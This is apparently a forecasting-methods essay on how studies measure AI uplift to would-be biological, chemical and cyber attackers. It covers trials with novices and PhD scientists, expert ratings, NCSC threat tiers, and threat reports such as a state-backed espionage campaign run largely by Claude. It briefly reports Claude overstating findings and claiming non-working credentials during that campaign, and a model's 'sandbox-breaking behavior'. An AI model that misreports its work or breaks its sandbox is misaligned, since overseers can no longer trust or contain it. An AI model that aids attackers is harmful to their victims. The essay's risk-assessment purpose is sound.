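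Zhang and colleagues' participants are harder to match to a type of attacker because they had no attack to plan and no budget. They resemble an educated person who knows how to use AI and is looking for technical answers. That person could become an attacker, but the study covers only the search for knowledge. Participants were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence in an answer, they scored about 45% with AI and 35% without it. Overconfidence does little harm on a test, but an attacker who trusted a wrong answer could waste weeks in the laboratory.

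The participants' time and motives also differed from an attacker's. The Active Site sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, which roughly meets Righetti's minimum for a serious attempt. A real attacker could continue for a year, and some participants who reached the later steps might have finished with more time. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. Someone driven by hatred might persist longer, but would also have to work in secret and without a safety team nearby.

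Access to AI is another difference. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, so a person using the ordinary products might get less help. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of AI users had little difficulty with safeguards, but that figure is the share of users whose written comments didn't indicate difficulty, and some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

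### The age of the laboratory evidence

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The public randomised laboratory studies used models from mid-2025, except for the Los Alamos pilot, which used an older one. Hong and colleagues list a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) among the few earlier sources on hands-on laboratory work. They describe this earlier work as small, short or both.

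Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still call the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. They add that "scaffolding", the software that lets a model make plans and use other tools, can raise its performance above that of the bare model. Active Site's participants used ordinary AI products, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Newer AI could help most with the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems, released since their trial, that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Only 12 of the 77 AI users completed this task, so better advice could raise the number who finish all three core tasks, even if AI became no better at teaching manual skills. A question about 2026 models therefore shouldn't resolve on the Active Site result unless its criteria explicitly accept evidence from older models.

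## Evidence on trained individuals, organised groups and states

Above the novice level, nearly all the public evidence on biological and chemical attacks comes from written exercises. Researchers have asked people with doctorates to write plans and laboratory protocols, and experts have graded the results. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without AI.

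Studies have weaker proxies for more capable attackers. People with doctorates are easy to recruit, so a trial can measure their uplift directly, at least on tasks that take a few days. Teams of two or three can imitate how a small group divides its labour, but not its money, its premises or the strain of keeping a secret for years. Researchers cannot recruit a state programme, so they have to rely on estimates of time saved, tests of whether AI can replace a rare specialist, and expert judgement. Cyber attacks are an exception because investigators can study real ones and sometimes learn who was behind them.

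### Two studies of early models

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) is still unusual because it tested people at two levels of training. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Participants wrote answers covering the stages of a biological attack, and graders scored the answers out of ten.

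AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experts seem to have gained more, but OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so the gap could come from the model rather than their training. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could reliably detect only a large effect (roughly 0.8 standard deviations).

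In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), fifteen small teams of differing expertise planned an attack over several weeks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's about 64% of the time. The result is no evidence of uplift, but fifteen teams are too few to rule out a useful amount.

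Both results are out of date, since RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and GPT-4 came out that March. Later trials have found clearer gains on written tasks, but they also changed the tasks, the scoring and the participants, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better models.

### Anthropic's trials with trained scientists

In 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute names the contractors but doesn't give the participants' qualifications, so a resolver can't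 tell from the summary which attacker the participants resemble.

People using Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% of the available marks, 2.53 times the control group's 25%. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for the model, the company could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for its ASL-3 protections, and released Opus 4 with them.

The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks, not of success rates. A plan can earn more marks without becoming more likely to succeed, because one mistake may be enough to make it fail. A question about whether AI "doubles an attacker's chance of success" therefore shouldn't resolve YES on this result.

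In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the system card, Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a protocol for a demanding virology task. The biologists had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. The rubric had 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the ten using an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet.

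Nobody produced a complete protocol. AI reduced the number of fatal errors, but the uplift was zero when success required a protocol with none. That measure may understate the progress, since an attacker with more time could correct some of the mistakes. Still, whether success is defined as "better protocols" or "working protocols" can by itself determine the answer to a question about PhD biologists.

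An earlier trial with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the trial with its successor. Participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. Small trials are weak evidence of a trend from one model to the next.

The table includes Anthropic's other trials and exercises with people. In the last two rows, each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models.

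| Model and task | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 people per group | Internet only | 2.53 times the control group's score |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 PhD-level biologists | 6 with internet only, 10 with Opus 4.6 | Fewer fatal errors, no complete protocol |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario | 10 PhD-level biologists | None | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
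| Mythos 5, attack scenario | 5 teams of three, each with one PhD biologist | None reported | Critical gaps in every plan |
| Mythos 5, chemical scenario | 7 PhD chemists | 3 PhD chemists with internet only | Moderate uplift |
| Mythos 5, crop defence | 3 teams with general microbiologists | 3 teams with plant disease specialists, also using AI | Two generalist teams beat all the specialists |
| Mythos 5.1, crop defence | 3 teams with general microbiologists | 2 teams with plant disease specialists, also using AI | Specialists marginally ahead |

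Several of these studies have no comparison group working without AI. In the two scenario trials, "uplift" means that graders or participants thought the model had helped. The three-person teams using Mythos 5 reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. The Active Site trial showed that such opinions are a poor substitute for measurements.

The label "non-expert" can also mislead resolvers. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic uses it for the three-person teams and for the chemists' exercise, although every team included a PhD biologist and every chemist had a doctorate. These participants were non-experts in weapons, and a resolver searching the card for evidence about novices could mistake their results for it.

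Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the three chemists without AI, but doesn't give a test result. With seven people in the AI group, a standard rank test would reach the 5% level only if a chemist without AI did better than someone with AI in at most one of the 21 possible pairs. The results may have met that condition, but the word "significant" isn't enough to establish that they did.

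### Can AI replace a specialist?

The crop-defence exercise in the last two rows comes closest among Anthropic's trials to testing substitution. The company calls the Mythos 5 version its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability, though it is disputed whether the evidence as a whole meets that threshold. The teams had 16 hours to design a strategy to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The specialists included two world-leading experts in closely related fields.

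Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. In its conclusions, Anthropic says that generalists outperformed specialists "overall", which leaves out the third generalist team. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good.

Everyone in the exercise had AI, so it can't show how much AI helped. Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, but no teams worked without AI to show how large that difference was on this task. The test is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it compared generalists with specialists who also had AI. A generalist who can keep up with them should also keep up with an unaided specialist, unless AI makes specialists worse.

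When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that generalists with AI can come close to specialists on a written plan of this kind, but they don't support the claim that generalists are better.

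The specialists' remaining advantage was that they could spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives. In one case they noticed a trade-off that the model hadn't mentioned. Missing a few such details might lower a grader's score only slightly but cause serious problems in a laboratory.

Newer results are similar. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's card for the model released that November, which reports two new scenarios with 16 participants each. A team with a subject expert submitted the highest-rated report, and no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants (13 in one scenario and 14 in the other) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is a claim about speed, and the plans they finished might still not work.

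thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. This matters to forecasters, because a question that resolves on Anthropic's verdict is partly about how the company weighs scores that have no agreed pass mark.

### What can stand in for a state programme

A trial needs many similar, willing participants. State biological weapons programmes are few, secret and unlike one another, and they would not take part. Even if ten states volunteered and researchers gave AI to five of them, the trial could detect only a very large effect. If all five programmes with AI succeeded, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if at most one of the other five succeeded. The trial would also take years, and AI would change long before it ended.

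One question in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was whether AI could let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Researchers can recruit entry-level biologists but have no state team to compare them with, so they must rely on what experts believe a state team could do.

Time saved is a more natural measure for states. Graders of the first crop-defence exercise estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and 72.5 on average. The teams took two working days, which suggests a 36-fold saving. But each team had two people, so if the graders meant one person's working days, the saving in labour would be only 18-fold.

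Nobody checked these estimates by doing the work without AI, and they vary greatly between tasks. For the submissions made with Mythos 5.2, graders put the figure at 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A question about time saved has to keep the task fixed, because comparing estimates across tasks would make it look as if Anthropic's June model saved almost five times as much time as its more capable November model.

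Speeding up one task doesn't speed up the whole programme by the same proportion either. Suppose design takes six months of a three-year programme, and the remaining work has to wait for it. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the programme would be only a sixth shorter. If other work were holding up the programme, it might not finish sooner at all. Estimates based on written plans provide little information about production and testing, where a state may spend most of its time.

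A model that can do the job of one leading specialist adds little for a government that has ten, but it might make a programme possible for a government that can't recruit any. The crop-defence exercise is therefore better evidence about aspiring programmes and well-funded private groups than about the most capable states.

Structured expert judgement can cover scenarios that experiments cannot test. Anthropic asks specialists to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, a 3 means that its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means that it is comparable to insights from a world-leading specialist. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and their median rating was 2. The median rating from biology experts for Mythos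 5.1 was also 2. As of the Mythos 5.1 card, no expert had given any model a 4.

Even a 2 could matter a good deal to a state programme, whose main constraint is time. Anthropic makes a related distinction in the Mythos Preview card. It calls uplift limited for actors who couldn't otherwise develop novel weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have the expertise. Anthropic repeated this judgement for Claude Sonnet 5, but concluded that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

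These panels are small, and their members disagree. Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, and the third gave it a 0, so the median is 3 but the mean is 2. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had decided that ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, would signal plausible CB-2 capability. On a panel of three chemists, that threshold would require all three to give a 4.

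Experts may also misjudge help outside their own field. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors in unfamiliar subjects. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes one way to make such judgements more accountable. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and the judgements of those who are accurate and well calibrated then get more weight. This is harder for state weapons programmes, because few good test questions have public answers.

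Reports of real use give some evidence about trained people and states, but they don't measure uplift. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. Leong's headline refers to attempts to build weapons, which goes further than Gounder's description, since research that could support a weapon may have another purpose. The five cases also don't show what the scientists could have done without Claude.

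States may also have better access to AI than other attackers. Anthropic believes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards. Trials that remove the safeguards therefore represent a state's access better than a lone attacker's.

### Cyber attacks by tier of attacker

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber defence, has published judgements for separate tiers of attacker. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) looked ahead to 2025. Part of the assessment looks like this:

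| Attackers | Phishing and other deception | Malware and exploits | Moving through a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift |

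The NCSC expected AI to help the weakest tier of attackers most with deception and not at all with moving through a network after breaking in. A question therefore needs to name the part of the attack as well as the tier. The NCSC's middle tier combines organised criminals and capable states, so it is a poor source for a question about only one of them.

In May 2025, the NCSC followed this with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold, which casts doubt on that forecast, although the conclusion came from the company's own evaluations, not an attack by a real group.

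Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a UK-based criminal with little skill who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built or fixed the core components without AI. If so, the uplift was large, because without AI the seller would have had no working product. The seller's customers are a second population that gained from AI without using it, and a study that gave them a chatbot would miss this gain.

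*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025, named it GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

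That percentage measures how much of the work AI did, not how much more the group achieved with AI. State hackers might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. If people did 10 to 20% of the work and nothing else limited them, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations as without AI, even if their chance of breaking into any one target hadn't changed.

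The group relied mostly on widely available tools, so the campaign might also look less advanced than its sponsor. The operation's RAND level would depend on its own resources, but whether it counted in a question about "state actors" would depend on who was behind it.

### What the operator's skill means when an agent does the work

In the virology trial, Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a biologist. These runs averaged 4.0 fatal errors, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by PhD-level biologists using the same model. On average, the biologists' training had no measurable benefit. But the best participant made two fatal errors and the best agent run made three, so some people may have improved on the model's work.

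The operator's skill seems to matter most for catching mistakes. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In the chemists' exercise with Mythos 5, people with more expertise also seemed to get more out of the model. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes overstated its findings or reported having login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

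Checking whether a step worked is much easier in a cyber attack than in a biological one. An agent can often find out in seconds whether a stolen password works, and try something else if it doesn't. A flaw in a biological protocol may stay hidden for weeks, and a novice may not know which step failed. AI agents should therefore reduce the importance of an operator's training sooner in cyber attacks than in biological ones. The ransomware seller fits this pattern, because someone who can't write malware can still see whether it runs.

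Tests of a model alone leave out the operator. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. This suggests that an operator may need less skill at finding flaws. A criminal would not necessarily have the same help, because Anthropic's public version of the model blocks high-risk cyber tasks and organisations have to apply for the less restricted one.

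As agents improve, the quality of an attack also becomes weaker evidence of the attacker's skill. Investigators could once often infer from sophisticated malware that its author was skilled, but an unskilled person may now be able to produce it. Anthropic could judge the ransomware seller's ability because it could see the person's requests to Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such record with an AI company. Low-skilled attackers will therefore be easiest to document among customers of commercial AI services, and a count of documented cases will miss those whom investigators mistake for experts.

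## Carrying a study result over to the attackers in the question

No published trial has recruited exactly the attackers described in a forecasting question, so forecasters have to infer what a trial's result means for those attackers, an inference called transfer. If the trial recruited the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions, forecasters can correct the result with arithmetic. If it left out some kinds of people, they need a new study or have to guess.

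A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the participants and the attackers using the same attributes, and note every difference.
2. For each difference, work out whether it changes uplift or only the success rate.
3. If the study measured uplift separately for different groups, reweight the groups to match the attackers.
4. Adjust for the other differences by judgement, and write down the direction and rough size of each adjustment.
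5. If the question is about attacks rather than laboratory tasks, account for the obstacles that the study left out.

### How participants differ from attackers

A difference that raises success in both arms of a trial may have little effect on uplift. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, higher reasoning scores went with better odds of growing cells by a similar factor in both arms: 1.95 with the internet alone and 1.84 with AI. (Only the first figure was statistically significant.)

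Even if a study finds that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor, a question about percentage points still needs an adjustment for the attackers' starting success rate. If AI doubles the odds, someone who would have succeeded 5% of the time now succeeds 9.5% of the time, a gain of 4.5 points. Someone who started at 50% gains 17 points, and someone who started at 95% gains about two.

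The table lists the main differences and my best guess at how each one biases the estimate.

| Difference | Typical participants | Likely bias when applied to attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | More schooling than most people, less than a specialist | Uplift too high for untrained people, unclear for specialists |
| Selection | Volunteers with free time and good reasoning | Success too high, uplift perhaps slightly too high |
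| Motive | Paid, with no wish to harm anyone | Uplift too low for determined attackers, too high for those who soon quit |
| Time | Hours to weeks | Either direction |
| Equipment | Supplied by the researchers | Success too high, uplift in points usually too high |
| Fear of arrest | None | Uplift usually too high |

It is hard to recruit study participants without favoring some kinds of people over others. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston, at universities and elsewhere, for people who could attend five days a week all summer. Many attackers also wouldn't have had the participants' training in using AI. The researchers tested whether participants' earlier experience with AI changed how much AI helped them grow cells. They found no significant effect (p = 0.12), but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

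The only evidence about motive is weak. Among people who attended nearly every session, AI users' lead at growing cells was about three points larger than among all participants. This fits the idea that AI helps determined people more.

For equipment, the size of the adjustment depends on what happens outside the laboratory. If one in three attackers would get past the remaining obstacles, with or without AI, a gain of 12 percentage points in the laboratory becomes a gain of four points in completed attempts. The ratio between the success rates with and without AI stays the same. If AI also helps with those obstacles, the gain will be larger than four points, which is why Righetti estimates laboratory and operational success separately.

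Attackers who fear arrest may avoid asking a commercial AI service the questions that would help them most, because the company could report them. But fear also keeps them from asking colleagues or posting on forums, which makes AI more valuable to them. Hong and colleagues barred both arms from seeking help from other people, so their trial already includes the effect of losing human help, but not the effect of avoiding risky questions to the AI.

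These biases don't all point the same way, and nobody has measured most of them. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's senior authors writes that we don't yet know whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. They might underestimate them, for example, because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well, or because other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

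### Reweighting the groups

Differences in training are the easiest to correct, provided that the study reports results by skill group. The uplift among the attackers is the sum, over all the groups, of each group's share of the attackers times its measured uplift:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Here *w* is a group's share of the attackers, and *u* is its uplift in percentage points. The shares must add up to one.

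In the following invented trial, AI adds one point for people without science training and 12 points for STEM graduates.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Share of trial | Share of attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No science training | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 75% | 20% |
| STEM graduates | 4% | 16% | 12 points | 25% | 80% |

The trial reports an uplift of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 points. Among the attackers, the uplift is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 9.8 points. For a question on whether AI adds at least five points, the answer for the attackers is therefore YES, even though the trial's headline result suggests NO.

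To carry over a ratio, the forecaster has to reweight the success rates with and without AI before dividing the first by the second. For these attackers the rates are 13.2% and 3.4%, a ratio of 3.9. Averaging the two groups' ratios (2 and 4) using the attackers' shares would give 3.6, which is wrong because the graduates account for a larger share of the baseline successes than of the attackers.

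The same caution applies to published averages. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the eight-week trial, estimates uplift for "the average novice", meaning the average across the people who enrolled, who were mostly science students.

When uplift is averaged across groups, each group should usually be weighted by its share of attempts rather than its share of people. By Righetti's estimates, STEM graduates make up about 9% of the people who could afford to try, but 23% of those who would try in a given year. This assumes that people who couldn't succeed try as often as those who could. Weighting Righetti's estimated laboratory gains by headcount gives an average uplift of 1.7 points, which is the right figure for a question about "a randomly chosen person". For a question about "a typical attacker", the gains should be weighted by attempts,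 which gives 3.3 points.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the graduates in the trial would gain as much from AI as the graduates among the attackers, so it corrects for training but not for motive, secrecy or anything else in the table of differences. It also assumes that the AI system, baseline, task and time limit are the same for both groups. Finally, it assumes that people work alone. A team of one graduate and three untrained friends may do much better than the average of its members.

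The forecaster also needs to know each group's share of the attackers, which is often little more than a guess. In the invented example, if graduates made up 40% of the attackers instead of 80%, the uplift would be 5.4 points. Calculating the uplift for several plausible mixes shows whether it crosses the question's threshold under any of them.

Reweighting can also make an estimate much less precise. If the invented trial had 100 people in each arm, the margin of error on its original result would be roughly five points either way. The margin on the reweighted result would be about 13 points, because most of the weight would rest on just 25 graduates in each arm.

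The formula fails if the study never sampled one of the groups. Suppose 20% of the attackers have no science training, 60% are STEM graduates and 20% have PhDs in biology. The first two groups contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 12 = 7.4 points. The PhDs contribute 0.2 times their uplift, which nobody has measured. If half of them would succeed without AI, their uplift could be anywhere from −50 to 50 points, so the total lies between −2.6 and 17.4. Even if we assume that AI doesn't make them worse, the range is still 7.4 to 17.4.

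Dropping the PhDs and dividing the 7.4 points by the remaining 80% of attackers gives 9.25, which is correct only if PhDs gain as much as the average of the other two groups. Leaving their term at zero is correct only if they gain nothing. The trial doesn't support either assumption, though either might be right.

Righetti's model assumes that AI doubles PhDs' laboratory success. Righetti acknowledges that this rests only on the reasoning that AI good enough to help STEM graduates might also help PhDs. Without the doubling, the total yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would fall only from about 1.4% to 1.25%, using the rounded inputs. But the answer to a question about PhDs alone would depend entirely on that assumption.

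The eight-week trial can't fill the gap, since none of its participants had a doctorate. Nor can it provide separate uplift figures on its main measure for the groups it did include, because only nine people completed all three core tasks. For this reason, Hong and colleagues ran subgroup tests only on the task of growing cells.

Active Site suggests extending the method to PhD students, which would be the most direct solution but would take a while. According to METR, the novice trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's dedicated work for over a year. Adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place, but trials with teams of experts are much harder because the experts are difficult to recruit and, if their task is to design something new, success is hard to define.

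The METR post also argues that the novice trial is informative about many other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. This correlation is a good reason to expect that a model that gets better at helping novices will also get better at other things. But it doesn't show how much a specialist would gain, since the specialist may already know what the model has learned.

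### How long attackers keep trying

Participants also differ from attackers in how long they keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of the remaining attackers quit each time the months spent double. The count starts at one month, the minimum for a serious attempt, so the share still trying after *t* months is roughly 1/*t*.

| Source | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
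| Past plots | 46–58% | 37–64% | 5–45% | 5–25% |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Righetti's 90% range | 20–60% | 7–40% | 2–30% | 1–20% |

The evidence is thin. For the first row, a researcher read public accounts of past plots, including bombings, and judged how many months each had taken to plan. The upper figure is higher at six months than at three, which is impossible for a single group of people, so the ranges presumably combine different sets of cases. Planning time is also an imperfect measure of persistence, because someone who built a bomb in two months and used it might have been willing to work for two years. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but acknowledged the obvious problem with applying these to terrorists.

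Participants in the eight-week trial attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Over those eight weeks they were more persistent than Righetti's attackers, half of whom would have given up after two months. But they worked only about one full-time month in total, which all of Righetti's attackers would do by definition. The trial therefore covers only the start of an attempt in terms of hours worked, and doesn't show what happens to the third of attackers who continue for three months or more.

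Those people matter a great deal. In the survey that Righetti used, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate without AI a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines these figures with estimates of persistence and finds that 63% of the successes would come from people who keep going for at least a year, and 85% from people who last at least six months. An eight-week trial therefore ends before most of the successes would occur. (More than 6% of the trial's internet arm did finish the core tasks, but these were simpler than the work in the survey.)

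A short trial could understate or overstate how useful AI would be to attackers. The two invented cases below use Righetti's estimate of persistence.

| How long the attacker lasts | Share of attackers | Uplift if AI pays off late | Uplift if AI only saves time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 months | 68% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 3–6 months | 16% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 6–12 months | 8% | 10 points | 2 points |
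| Over 12 months | 8% | 20 points | 0 points |
| All attackers | 100% | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |

A trial lasting about a month would give a result close to the first row. That result would miss most of the uplift in the first case and exaggerate it in the second. The averages come from the same formula as before, with durations in place of skill groups, and the formula has the same weakness because nobody has measured the lower rows.

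Persistence may also depend on the attacker's skill and on AI. Righetti uses the same estimate for everyone, but notes that PhDs might try for longer because they expect to succeed. AI could also lead novices to try for longer. In the eight-week trial, participants who used AI got further through the tasks before failing, and an attacker who is making progress has a reason to continue. A trial that pays people to attend can't measure this effect.

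### From laboratory success to outbreaks

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys that link AI capabilities to the risk of a large outbreak. The surveys are useful because they include what laboratory trials leave out, but this also makes their results hard to apply to a particular attacker.

The first took place before the trial and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It involved 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April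 2025.

The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out the key laboratory work. Their median was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the troubleshooting test. The troubleshooting figure may be higher because a model that matches top virologists could help trained people as well as novices, and the outcome includes attacks by both.

It also matters who counts as a non-expert. If I put this scenario into Righetti's model and leave the rate of trying unchanged, enabling half of STEM graduates gives a yearly risk of about 2%, while enabling half of everyone without a biology PhD gives nearly 9%. (Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's.)

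The second survey asked people to predict the result of the eight-week trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report answers from 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

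Virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. But the virologists' medians imply a relative increase of only a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists may have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. The groups were small, so I wouldn't read much into this, but it shows that a forecaster can be wrong about the baseline and closer on relative uplift.

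Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, their median risk estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median was 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

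A fivefold increase in novices' success raised the forecast risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, only slightly more than double. One explanation is that much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Suppose one part of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed. To produce those two forecasts, the first part must start at 0.1% and the fixed part must be 0.2%. A tenfold increase would then bring the total to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%.

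This neat fit doesn't prove that novices account for a third of the risk. The forecasters may have taken a large gain among novices as a sign that AI would help trained people too. For example, the risk from novices could rise from 0.05% to 0.25% and the risk from trained people from 0.1% to 0.3%, while everything else stayed at 0.15%. The total would again go from 0.3% to 0.7%, but novices would be responsible for only half of the increase.

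"Everything else" includes accidents as well as attacks by groups and states, because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused. The earlier survey's wording, "human-caused epidemic", doesn't exclude accidents either. A forecaster therefore can't get the risk from lone novices from either survey. To provide it, a future survey would have to ask separately about accidents and each kind of attacker, and ask how a given trial result would change each forecast.

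## Writing the question and matching it to a proxy

Asking separately about each kind of attacker takes nine decisions. Their order matters because each one narrows the choices that follow.

1. Name the decision that the forecast should inform. A company deciding whether to verify users' identities before it answers advanced biology questions needs to know about novices. A government deciding how closely to watch other states' laboratories needs to know how much time AI saves experts.
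2. Name the attacker, including the number of people and who backs them.
3. Set a skill floor and ceiling that a recruiter could check, using courses, degrees or weeks of laboratory work.
4. State the budget, the facilities and the time limit, in working hours as well as months.
5. Name the baseline and its date.
6. Choose a proxy, and say which of a study's measures counts.
7. Set the size of the effect, and say how certain the result must be.
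8. Name the source, and say who decides if the source is unclear.
9. Say what happens if the only evidence concerns different people, or if there is none.

The baseline is easy to overlook because a study can look like an ordinary uplift trial but lack the usual comparison. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a trial that compared how much its Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing model, helped novices plan a biological attack. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators, and those made with Beam scored lower. This comparison helps in judging whether releasing Beam adds to the risk, although the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. It can't show what either model adds to internet search, so a question with a search baseline shouldn't resolve NO because of it.

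The proxy can change while a question is open. Hong and colleagues lowered the yield required in one core task to a fifth of the original figure after their trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. They did this because of limits on the materials they had supplied. A question that had copied the original figure would no longer have matched the published result. A safer question uses the criterion in the published analysis, provided the researchers fixed it before unblinding.

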